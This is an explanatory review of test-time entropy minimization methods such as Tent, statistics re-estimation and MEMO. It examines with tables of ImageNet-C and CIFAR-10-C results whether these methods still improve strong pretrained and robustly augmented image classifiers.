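# Does test-time entropy minimization still help strong pretrained and robust image models?

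## What is test-time entropy minimization, and why might a strong model not need it?

Test-time entropy minimization adjusts an image classifier after deployment, using only the unlabelled images it has to classify. It changes a small part of the network to make the predicted class probabilities more concentrated, in the hope that more confident predictions will also be correct more often. The backbone is the pretrained network being adapted, and the frozen model is the same network without adaptation. Researchers first reported large gains on backbones that fail badly on unfamiliar images. Much stronger backbones are now common, and it is not obvious that the method can improve them much.

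### Shifted images and no labels

Test-time entropy minimization is meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the images a network trained on (the source) and the images it meets in use (the target). *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of X-ray images from a different machine, dirt on a quality-control camera, and a car driving into a sandstorm. The paper deals with a narrow form of distribution shift called covariate shift, in which pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x) while pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). Here pₛ and pₜ are probabilities at the source and target, x is an image, and y is its label. The images change, for example when dogs are photographed in fog, but the right label for any given image stays the same.

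In cases like these, the damage usually persists over many images in a row. The sandstorm lasts a while, so earlier images carry information about later ones even without labels.

Older approaches use that information but require additional data or training. Fine-tuning needs labels for the target images. Domain adaptation needs the original training set because it trains on source and target images together. Test-time training adds a second task to the original training, such as recognizing an image's rotation, and continues training on that task during use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) dropped all of these requirements in *Tent*, whose "fully test-time" setting supplies only the trained parameters and the unlabelled target images. They argued that a model's distributor may withhold its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing that data during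 testing may take too much computation. Both reasons are stronger for a backbone pretrained on billions of images.

### The entropy objective

Without labels or source data, the training signal has to come from the network's own output. For each image the classifier outputs a probability pₖ for every class k. The Shannon entropy of that output is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With three classes and natural logarithms, the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90 and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has 0.39. Minimizing entropy moves the first output towards the second. The formula doesn't include the true class, so minimization increases the model's confidence in its prediction whether or not that prediction is correct.

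Entropy minimization can therefore only help if more confident predictions are more likely to be correct, an assumption that *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) states for the whole family of methods. Wang and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy did have lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. Across all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, they also found a positive but fairly weak rank correlation (0.22) between how much adaptation changed the entropy and how much it changed the loss.

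Minimizing entropy on a single image has a degenerate solution, in which the network gives all the probability to the class that already leads and entropy falls to zero. Tent makes this less likely by minimizing the mean entropy over a batch and changing only parameters that every image in the batch shares, so it cannot sharpen each prediction separately. The network can still lower its entropy by predicting the same class for nearly every image, a failure known as collapse.

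### Batch normalization and one Tent update

The parameters that Tent changes sit in the network's normalization layers. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network of the original ImageNet experiments, these layers use batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, defined as follows. Take one channel of activations and let x₁, …, xₘ be its values over a whole batch, counting every image and every position within it. Then

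μ = (1/m) Σᵢ xᵢ  and  σ² = (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)  and  yᵢ = γ x̂ᵢ + β

The normalized values x̂ᵢ have mean zero and variance one (ε is a small constant for numerical stability). The scale γ and shift β are the affine parameters. The network learns them during training, and they let it undo the normalization where that helps.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. For ordinary use, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced them with fixed averages accumulated over training, so that the output for an image would depend on that image alone. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, still gives the same rule and reason.

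Those stored averages cause problems under distribution shift. If fog washes out every incoming image, for example, the activations in a channel have a different mean and variance from the stored ones. Normalizing with the stored values then no longer gives them zero mean and unit variance, so every later layer receives inputs on a scale that didn't occur in training.

The direct remedy is statistics re-estimation: discard the stored μ and σ² and compute new ones from the test images. It needs no labels and no gradient. Schneider and colleagues studied it on its own and found that a plain ResNet-50 needs about 8 images to overtake the frozen model, with the gain levelling off after 16 to 32. For very small batches they blend old and new values,

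μ̄ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

and treat the variance likewise. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images' worth of weight the training statistics keep. With N = 16, even a single test image improved on the frozen model.

Tent re-estimates the statistics and then adds a gradient step. At the start it collects γ and β from every normalization layer and channel, fixes all the other weights, and throws away the stored statistics. Each batch (64 images in the ImageNet experiments) then goes through the same cycle:

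1. The images pass forward through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ² from this batch, normalizes, and applies the current γ and β.
2. The class probabilities at the end are the predictions for this batch. They are final.
3. The method averages the entropy H over the batch, and backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to γ and β.
4. Every affine parameter takes a small step downhill: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the learning rate, 0.00025 on ImageNet. (The method diagram in *Tent* prints plus signs here, which would raise the entropy.)
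5. The next batch arrives and passes through the network with the updated γ and β.

Each batch therefore benefits only from updates on earlier batches. This is called online adaptation. In offline adaptation, the model first adapts over one or more passes through the whole test set, then makes its predictions.

The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the network. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the adjustable part this small because, in their setting, the weights are the only remaining record of the source data, and large changes could destroy it. In their ablations, updating all parameters never improved on the frozen model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but got worse with further optimization. Skipping the re-estimation step raised errors.

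Without the gradient step, Tent only re-estimates statistics, so re-estimation alone is the natural control. Any effect it has on its own does not come from minimizing entropy. Researchers still make this comparison; *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), for example, uses re-estimation as its gradient-free reference for Tent. The two steps may also change the network's features differently. When Wang and colleagues examined features under Gaussian noise, re-estimation moved them back towards those of clean images, while Tent moved them closer to those of a model trained on the true test labels.

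### Layer normalization has nothing to re-estimate

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, take the average in the other direction. For a single input, let a₁, …, a_H be the values of the H units in a layer. Then

μ = (1/H) Σᵢ aᵢ  and  σ = √((1/H) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ)²)

yᵢ = γᵢ (aᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

Layer normalization computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the units of one input, not over a batch. It therefore performs the same computation in training and in use, and doesn't need to store a mean or variance. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats it as a function of one sample, whether or not that sample belongs to a batch. If fog changes an image's activations, that image's μ and σ change too, even in a frozen model.

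On a backbone with layer normalization, such as a vision transformer or a ConvNeXt, Tent has no batch statistics to re-estimate, so only its gradient steps on γ and β remain. Older results on batch-normalized networks may therefore include a gain from re-estimating those statistics that these backbones can't get.

### The test sets

Nearly all of the evidence comes from variants of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Some variants add synthetic damage to existing photographs (corruption shift), and others use different images (natural shift).

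ImageNet-C is the standard test set for corruption shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital artefacts such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions.

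Four other sets cover natural shift, and they differ greatly. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary images in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

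Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. The dataset has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. They found the images by searching for "sketch of" plus the class name, then cleaned the results by hand.

Results on ImageNet-A need more careful interpretation than results on the other datasets. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded unmodified photographs for 200 classes and deleted every one that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and 80 made the final set after further selection. The full set has 7,500 images, and the collectors estimate that people classify roughly 90% of them correctly. Because a ResNet-50 does terribly on ImageNet-A by construction,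 a different backbone starts with an advantage unrelated to adaptation.

### Measuring a gain

Papers on ImageNet-C report results on two scales. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, because some corruptions are harder than others. If E(s, c) is the network's error under corruption c at severity s, then

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

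and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. A network can score above 100, as the small network SqueezeNet does with 104.4, so mCE is not an error rate. The other scale is the plain average of the errors, which *Tent* uses. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets out both formulas side by side. The distance between them is large: the frozen ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7 has an average error of 60.8%, going by the accuracy that Schneider and colleagues report. Anyone who compares an mCE from one paper with an error from another can find a gain where none exists.

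Whether the method still appears to work on a strong backbone also depends on how we measure the gain. The absolute gain is the frozen model's error minus the adapted model's error, in percentage points. The relative gain is that difference divided by the frozen model's error. Suppose adaptation reduces a weak backbone's error from 60% to 45% and a strong one's from 20% to 15%. The absolute gain is 15 points for the weak backbone and only 5 for the strong one, but the relative gain is 25% for both.

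### Tent's result on ImageNet-C

Wang and colleagues adapted a plain ResNet-50 online and reached an average error of 44.0%. Re-estimating statistics alone gave 49.9%. They compared these results with networks that were trained for robustness and then frozen. The best single method for training those networks was adversarial noise training (ANT), which uses images with deliberately harmful noise and had an error of 50.2%. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image operations, had 51.7%. ANT combined with training on restyled images (SIN) had 47.4%.

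| ResNet-50 training | At test time | Average error on ImageNet-C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Frozen | 60.8% | Schneider and colleagues |
| Plain | Statistics re-estimation | 49.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Plain | Tent, online | 44.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Plain | Tent, offline | 42.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| AugMix | Frozen | 51.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| ANT | Frozen | 50.2% | Wang and colleagues |
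| ANT and SIN | Frozen | 47.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| ANT | Statistics re-estimation | 42.0% | Schneider and colleagues |

The error rate falls 16.8 points, from 60.8% to 44.0%, but about 11 of those points come from re-estimation and only about 6 from the gradient steps. This split is approximate because the frozen figure comes from a different paper. It is probably close, since the two groups separately measured re-estimation on a plain ResNet-50 and got 49.9% and 49.3%. Wang and colleagues put Tent's relative improvement over re-estimation at 18%, which is hard to reconcile with their own error rates. The drop from 49.9% to 44.0% is a relative improvement of 12%, and even the offline result gives only 15%.

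The result was impressive in 2020 because a few gradient steps on an ordinary network had beaten methods that change the whole training process. But the comparison is between adaptation and robust training, and a user can do both. It doesn't include a model trained with ANT or AugMix and then adapted with Tent.

Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of a network trained with ANT, and its error fell from 49.6% in their measurement to 42.0% (last row of the table). That is lower than Tent's online result on the plain network, and re-estimating the statistics took no gradient steps. They used 4,096 images for the statistics where Tent used 64, although most of the benefit comes with far fewer than 4,096. So the benefits of fresh statistics and robust training combine, at least here. These results don't show whether entropy minimization would reduce the error further.

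Tent also had limits that don't show up on a corruption benchmark. Wang and colleagues found no improvement from adapting on ImageNet-V2, even though the frozen model makes more errors there than on the original test set.

### Redundancy or complementarity

There are two reasonable guesses about what happens as the backbone gets better, and they point in opposite directions.

One possible reason is that a robust model has little left to correct. This idea draws on Schneider and colleagues' experiments. For a ResNeXt-101 (a larger relative of ResNet) trained on ImageNet alone, re-estimation lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it lowered mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for the largest Instagram model it worsened mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. They concluded that "large scale pre-training alleviates the need for adaptation", and suggested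 that very large training sets might do so in general.

The reasoning is plausible. Re-estimation corrects a mismatch between stored and actual statistics, and a network that has already seen almost every kind of picture may have little mismatch to correct. Entropy minimization may also do less for a strong model, which is already confident about most images and so has less entropy to reduce. But the Instagram experiment tested only re-estimation, the gradient-free half of Tent, so it can't settle what entropy minimization would do.

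The opposite guess is that entropy minimization helps a strong model more, because better predictions are better training signals. Entropy minimization trains a network on its own output. *EviATTA* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, says such signals tend to be noisy and miscalibrated under shift, so errors accumulate. Tent's worst result looks like an example of this. A digit classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) got 71.3% of photographed house numbers (SVHN) wrong, and adaptation, which made the model more confident in these mostly wrong predictions, raised the error to 79.8%.

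This should be less of a problem with a stronger backbone. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports a related finding that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt. The finding comes from EATA, a successor to Tent that skips those images. A strong backbone presumably makes fewer high-entropy predictions. Wang and colleagues suggested that better uncertainty estimates could improve adaptation.

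In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak (2021) makes the boldest claim on this side, that self-learning can always improve a model further, whatever its architecture, size or pretraining. Self-learning means entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling, which trains the network on its own predicted labels. Less than a year earlier, Rusak had also co-written the paper that reported the Instagram experiment. The later claim allows a few epochs of adaptation, which is more than a single online pass.

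A smaller absolute gain on a strong backbone would fit either guess, because a model with 20% error has fewer mistakes to remove than a weaker one. The relative gain, meaning the fraction of errors removed, distinguishes them better. This fraction should shrink towards zero as the frozen model improves if entropy minimization is redundant, and hold steady or grow if entropy minimization is complementary.

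## Do more pretraining data, a larger model or robust augmentation remove the gain?

The redundancy argument rests mostly on experiments from 2020 that only re-estimated batch-normalization statistics. A year later, some of the same researchers minimized entropy on the same backbones and found gains on nearly all of them. The two results are compatible because pretraining data and robust augmentation affect different parts of Tent, which re-estimates the statistics and also takes gradient steps to minimize entropy. On ImageNet-C, pretraining on billions of photographs removes the gain from re-estimating the statistics but leaves most of the gain from the gradient steps. Robust augmentation preserves much of the gain from re-estimation but sharply reduces the gain from the gradient steps.

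### Re-estimating statistics on stronger backbones

The claim that large-scale pretraining removes the need for adaptation comes from Schneider and colleagues. Their Instagram-pretrained networks either gained almost nothing from re-estimation or got worse.

Their results for robust augmentation look quite different. The strongest recipe they tried combines AugMix with DeepAugment, which alters training images by running them through an image-to-image network. Re-estimation lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained this way from 53.6 to 45.4, and that of a ResNeXt-101 from 44.5 to 38.0, a reduction of about 15% for each. The reduction was 19% for the plain ResNet-50, 15% for the plain ResNeXt-101, and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix alone (65.3 to 51.0). So a network trained on heavily altered images still stores statistics that don't fit fog or noise, and replacing them helps it about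 as much as it helps a plain network. Eight images were enough to bring the ResNet-50 with both augmentations down to 48.4.

There was one exception among the robust networks. Assemble Net, a ResNet-50 variant that combines many training improvements, went only from 52.3 to 50.1.

Depth made little difference to the gain. mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 for a plain ResNet with 50 layers, from 69.0 to 59.1 with 101 layers, and from 69.3 to 58.0 with 152 layers. Across 25 standard ImageNet architectures, the improvement was typically around 10 points.

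A group at Google independently found the same problem with pretraining. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recomputed the statistics for each test batch and reached 60.3 mCE with a plain ResNet-50. They also tried one pretrained model, an EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student, in which a student network learns from a teacher's labels on 300 million extra images. Re-estimation worsened both its accuracy and its calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on ImageNet-C. They show this only in a graph, so there is no exact number to compare with the Instagram results. The abstract calls the results with pretraining "mixed", but the main text's "negative" is more accurate, because the only pretrained model they tried got worse.

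Nado and colleagues suspect that such a large pretraining set already contains many images resembling the corruptions. The stored statistics would then reflect those images, and would draw on vastly more data than one test batch. That's plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it. It is also consistent with their result on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the training data. There, re-estimating the statistics lowered a plain ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. If the stored statistics still fit the test images, replacing them with estimates from a single batch can lower accuracy without any benefit to offset the loss.

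Nado's explanation can be checked more directly. Schneider and colleagues measured how far a ResNet-50's statistics on corrupted images are from its statistics on clean ones, averaged over layers, and found that this distance correlates with the network's error. If Nado's explanation is right, the distance should be much smaller for a network pretrained on Instagram images.

Neither group took a gradient step on its pretrained networks.

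### Entropy minimization on the same backbones

Rusak ran the missing experiment in 2021. The experiments use Tent's objective and adjust the same parameters, but the main ones are offline. For each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C, a separate copy of the backbone adapts on all 50,000 images before making its predictions.

This schedule allows several passes over the images, but one pass of entropy minimization worked best for the plain ResNet-50 and for the plain and robust ResNeXt-101s. The largest network also ran for one pass, because compute was limited. Only the Instagram ResNeXt-101 used four passes.

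The tuning is more careful than in most earlier work. ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter. Rusak chose the learning rate and number of passes on those, then kept them fixed for the 15 test corruptions. This avoids tuning on the test corruptions, but the development corruptions use the same 50,000 photographs, and choosing the best settings requires their labels. Someone deploying a classifier would have to borrow these settings or build a labelled development set.

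All the networks below except EfficientNet-L2 also used re-estimated statistics. Rusak kept that model's original statistics because the earlier Instagram results suggested that changing them wouldn't help.

| Backbone | Frozen mCE | After entropy minimization | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.7 | 51.6 | 25.1 | 33% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 33% |
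| DenseNet-161, ImageNet only | 66.4 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 28% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 42.6 | 11.0 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 40.8 | 10.9 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 20% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3 | 23.0 | 5.3 | 19% |

Gains and percentages here are in mCE. The absolute gain falls steadily from top to bottom. The relative gain drops from about a third for the plain networks to about a fifth for the first strong network. It barely changes after that, even though the frozen mCE nearly halves again between the robust ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2.

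Even the small dip in the last row may be an artefact, because the frozen score of 28.3 comes from the network's original publication, while Rusak's copy scored 28.9 before adaptation. Measured from 28.9, the gain is 5.9 points, or 20%.

The relative gain doesn't approach zero anywhere in this range, so these results don't fit the redundancy view. The gain also isn't constant across the range, so the complementary view isn't right either, at least for the combined effect of statistics and gradient steps.

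This pattern doesn't come from dividing by AlexNet's errors. For the Instagram ResNeXt-101, entropy minimization lowers the unnormalized average error over the 15 corruptions from 41.2% with re-estimated statistics to 32.3%, a relative gain of 22%, which is almost the same as in mCE. Chance can't explain the pattern either, because results over three random seeds on a plain ResNet-50 varied by roughly a hundredth of the smallest improvement in the paper.

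Size alone seems to matter very little. The plain ResNeXt-101 has 88 million parameters and the ResNet-50 has 26 million, yet mCE falls by a third for both. EfficientNet-L2 is larger still, at 480 million, but its result doesn't isolate the effect of size because it also differs in architecture, pretraining data and training procedure.

The gains from adaptation and robust augmentation partly overlap. An adapted plain ResNet-50 scores 51.6 (lower is better), slightly ahead of a frozen one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, at 53.6. For ResNeXt-101, the two are about equal, at 44.3 and 44.5. If the gains were independent, adapting the robust ResNet-50 would bring it to around 28, but it reaches 42.6. That is still well below what either method achieves alone.

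For the more robust networks, most of the improvement comes at severities 4 and 5, where the images are badly damaged, while plain networks also improve substantially on mild damage. The robust ResNeXt-101, for example, loses little accuracy when brightness changes, and entropy minimization raised its error there slightly, from 22.6% to 23.2%. The 9-point gain in the table is therefore unlikely for images that are only a little too bright.

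The paper's headline result, 22.0 mCE for EfficientNet-L2, isn't an entropy-minimization result. It comes from robust pseudo-labelling, a close relative in which the network takes its most probable class i as the label and minimizes

(1 − pᵢ^q) / q

where pᵢ is the probability of that class and q is 0.8. As q approaches zero this becomes the usual −log pᵢ. With q at 0.8, the loss puts less weight on images where the network gives its own label a low probability, which limits the damage from wrong labels. It beats entropy minimization by about one point on most of these backbones, and the two are level on the Instagram network (40.9 and 40.8). So the choice of loss makes little difference to the pattern.

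### How much comes from the gradient steps

Pretraining and augmentation differ greatly in how the gain splits between re-estimation and entropy minimization, which the totals don't show. The entropy part is the gain from the gradient steps, calculated as the mCE after re-estimation alone minus the mCE after entropy minimization. The second and third columns below give the split on the test corruptions, and the last column gives the entropy part on the held-out corruptions.

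| Backbone | Statistics part | Entropy part | Entropy part, held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 14.5 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.2 | 2.8 | – |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 9.8 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | −0.1 | 11.0 | 8.3 |

Robust augmentation reduces the gain from entropy minimization to about a quarter of its size on ResNet-50 and a fifth on ResNeXt-101. Instagram pretraining removes the gain from re-estimating statistics, but the gain from entropy minimization stays nearly as large as the plain network's. Almost all of the Instagram network's 10.9-point gain comes from gradient steps, which is why re-estimation alone did not produce it.

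The contrast is sharper in relative terms. After the statistics are re-estimated, the gradient steps remove 17% of the remaining mCE on the plain ResNet-50, 22% on the plain ResNeXt-101 and 21% on the Instagram-pretrained one, but only 6% and 7% on the two networks with robust augmentation. EfficientNet-L2 kept its old statistics, so its whole gain of about 20% comes from gradient steps.

For the robust networks, the gain is the difference between scores from two papers. The scores after re-estimation (45.4 and 38.0) are from Schneider and colleagues, who mostly used thousands of images for the statistics. The scores after entropy minimization are from Rusak, who used batches of 128 or 32. Smaller batches give slightly noisier statistics, but the effect should be small, since Rusak's re-estimated score for the plain ResNeXt-101 was 56.8, against 56.7 in Schneider's paper, and the Instagram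 scores differed by only 0.2. The two papers also share several authors and use the same published networks.

The last column doesn't have this problem, because all its numbers come from one paper. Rusak's tuning runs on the held-out corruptions record the error before any gradient step. For the plain ResNet-50, that starting error is 60.2, well below the frozen model's 69.5, so the normalization statistics must already have been updated. The ResNeXt-101 runs appear to start the same way. From there, entropy minimization lowered the error of the plain ResNeXt-101 from 53.6 to 43.0, the Instagram one from 47.4 to 39.1, and the robust one from 37.4 to 35.4. These are the best results on the data used for tuning, so they slightly overstate the gains, but by much too little to explain why the robust model gained only 2 points while the other two gained 8 or more.

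The split also depends on the order of the steps. Re-estimation comes first, so anything that either step could have fixed counts toward its share. This doesn't affect the Instagram result, because re-estimation fixed nothing there.

Entropy minimization helps the robust ResNet-50 less than the plain one, partly because the robust network has less error to recover, but also because the gradient steps recover a smaller share of it. On uncorrupted images, the plain and robust networks have almost the same error, 23.9% and 23.3%. After re-estimation, their errors on ImageNet-C are 49.3% and 35.5%, so the corruptions still add about 25 and 12 points. A rough conversion from mCE to error suggests that the gradient steps recover about 8 of the 25 points for the plain network and 2 of the 12 for the robust one, or around a third and a sixth.

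The two parts even change the network's confidence in opposite directions. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation made a ResNet-50 slightly less confident on ImageNet-C and better calibrated. Rusak found that adaptation raised a plain ResNet-50's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points. (The paper prints identical calibration figures for entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labelling, so one set may be a copying error. The direction is what the objective would lead anyone to expect.)

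### The CIFAR-10-C exception

The pattern for robust augmentation doesn't hold for small images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Rusak adapted two wide ResNets on CIFAR-10-C, and this time all the error rates come from one paper.

Re-estimating the statistics cut the plain network's error from 26.5% to 14.4%, and entropy minimization then cut it to 13.3%. The AugMix network's error fell from 11.2% to 10.8% and then to 8.5%. So here robust augmentation almost removed the gain from re-estimating statistics, which fell from 12.1 points to 0.4, but the gain from entropy minimization rose from 1.1 points to 2.3. This is the reverse of the ImageNet-C result.

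For the AugMix network, re-estimation raised the error on 10 of the 15 corruptions. It lowered the average error only because of large improvements on a few others, such as pixelation (16.8% to 10.1%). Entropy minimization then brought the error below the frozen model's on 14 of the 15 corruptions and level with it on the last. Someone who tested only re-estimation would have concluded that this network had almost nothing to gain.

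The plain network has 36 million parameters and the AugMix network only 2.2 million, and their depths also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. A second plain network with a different shape gained 1.0 point from entropy minimization, which suggests that such a small contribution is typical of plain networks on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix alone is also milder than AugMix with DeepAugment. The entropy-minimization table for ImageNet-C has no backbone trained with AugMix alone, so the smaller contribution there could be due to DeepAugment, the combination, or having 1,000 classes instead of 10. On both datasets, the total relative gain is smaller with robust augmentation, falling from 50% to 24% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33% to 21% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

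### Learning rates and repeated passes

The network in the Instagram result adapted over four passes through the test images, rather than the single pass used in Tent, but in the tuning runs the first pass gave roughly 80% of the gain. One pass at the chosen learning rate lowered mCE on the held-out corruptions from 47.4 to 40.9, and three more passes lowered it to 39.1. With a learning rate ten times higher, a single pass reached 40.4. These single-pass results are still offline, and an online run would do somewhat worse.

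For a plain ResNet-50, the change of protocol lowers mCE by about 2 points. Rusak lists Tent at 53.5 and the retuned version at 51.6.

In the same runs, the method was very sensitive to the learning rate. At ten times the best rate, one pass took the plain ResNet-50 to 72.5 mCE, worse than the frozen model, and five passes took it to 131.2, worse than AlexNet. The gains in the first table therefore depend on a learning rate chosen using labelled images.

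Pretraining on Instagram appears to make adaptation much more tolerant of a high learning rate. The higher rate that gave the Instagram ResNeXt-101 its 40.4 took the plain ResNeXt-101 to 92.2 after one pass. Robust augmentation gave less protection. At that rate, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix rose from 37.4 to 46.4 after one pass and to 90.8 after two. These results cover only one network of each kind, but they fit the idea that better predictions provide better training signals. A robust network that stands to gain only 2 points from adaptation can lose more than 50 with badly chosen settings.

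Even successful adaptation can lower accuracy on other images. After a plain ResNet-50 adapted to corruptions at the highest severity, its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. Rusak restored the clean statistics for this test, so the loss comes from the changed affine parameters. Adapting to the mildest corruptions caused no loss.

### Adapting to a single image

All of these gains assume a long run of images with the same damage. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, asked what a model can do with only one. To avoid merely sharpening one prediction, they make altered copies of the image with AugMix operations, 64 of them for ResNet-50. The model predicts a class distribution for each copy, and the method averages them:

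p̄(y) = (1/B) Σᵢ p(y | x̃ᵢ)

where B is the number of copies and x̃ᵢ is the i-th copy. The model then takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of this average, H(p̄), and classifies the original image.

Averaging the predictions before computing entropy changes the objective. Suppose the model is certain that one copy shows a dog and equally certain that another shows a cat. Each prediction has zero entropy, so Tent's objective is already at its minimum. The averaged prediction is half dog and half cat, with an entropy of 0.69, which can be reduced only by making the predictions agree. MEMO also updates every parameter and handles each image independently. For networks with batch normalization, it also re-estimates the normalization statistics from the single test image, giving the training statistics the weight of 16 images.

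Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with simple entropy minimization on one image, which is Tent with a batch size of one and a reset after each image. The comparison covers three ResNet-50s and a small robust vision transformer called RVT*. One of the ResNet-50s trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and moment exchange, which mixes feature statistics between images. All figures are mCE on ImageNet-C:

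| Backbone | Frozen | One-image statistics | With simple entropy minimization | With MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 76.7 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 40.6 |

Simple entropy minimization adds only 1.0 point here beyond the gain from the new statistics on the plain ResNet-50, 0.6 on the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 0.1 on the transformer. The 10 points it adds on a plain ResNet-50 in Rusak's experiments evidently come from accumulating small steps over many images with the same corruption.

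MEMO adds 1.5 points beyond the statistics on both the plain ResNet-50 and the one with DeepAugment and AugMix, so robust augmentation doesn't shrink its contribution. On RVT*, a transformer and the strongest frozen model of the four, it adds 7.4 points. This is the clearest case of a better backbone gaining more, in both absolute and relative terms. MEMO reduces mCE by 18% on RVT* and by 9% on the plain ResNet-50.

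There is little basis for crediting this to the transformer's strength, because the two architectures differ and Zhang and colleagues used a different optimizer for RVT*, with a separate search for its settings. They also tried several optimizers and settings for Tent on RVT*, and these generally did worse than the default. Lowering entropy alone did almost nothing for RVT*, which benefits instead from the agreement between altered copies, perhaps together with the freedom to change every weight.

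### Later variants and a backbone that got worse

Later and concurrent work has mainly improved test-time entropy minimization on plain networks. EATA, which skips high-entropy images and penalizes large changes to important weights, reaches 51.2 mCE on a plain ResNet-50 in Rusak's comparison. Rusak writes that both methods proposed there beat EATA, but one of them, entropy minimization, is slightly worse at 51.6.

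Mummadi and colleagues achieved a larger improvement in 2021. They replaced the entropy loss with one that still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident, added a term that rewards varied predictions across a batch, and put a small trainable module in front of the network to undo part of the damage to the image. At the highest severity, their version cut a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 46.9%, compared with 54.7% for Rusak's entropy minimization. The new loss is especially relevant to strong backbones because ordinary entropy has almost no gradient once a prediction is nearly certain. Mummadi and colleagues also adapted a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, so a second group has at least applied Tent and its variants to a robust model.

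Rusak's conclusion has changed less than the 2020 finding about pretraining. That finding still holds for statistics re-estimation, and Nado's results with a pretrained EfficientNet support it, but it no longer supports a claim about adaptation in general. Rusak's claim that self-learning can always improve a model further is also too strong, because the paper itself contains a counterexample.

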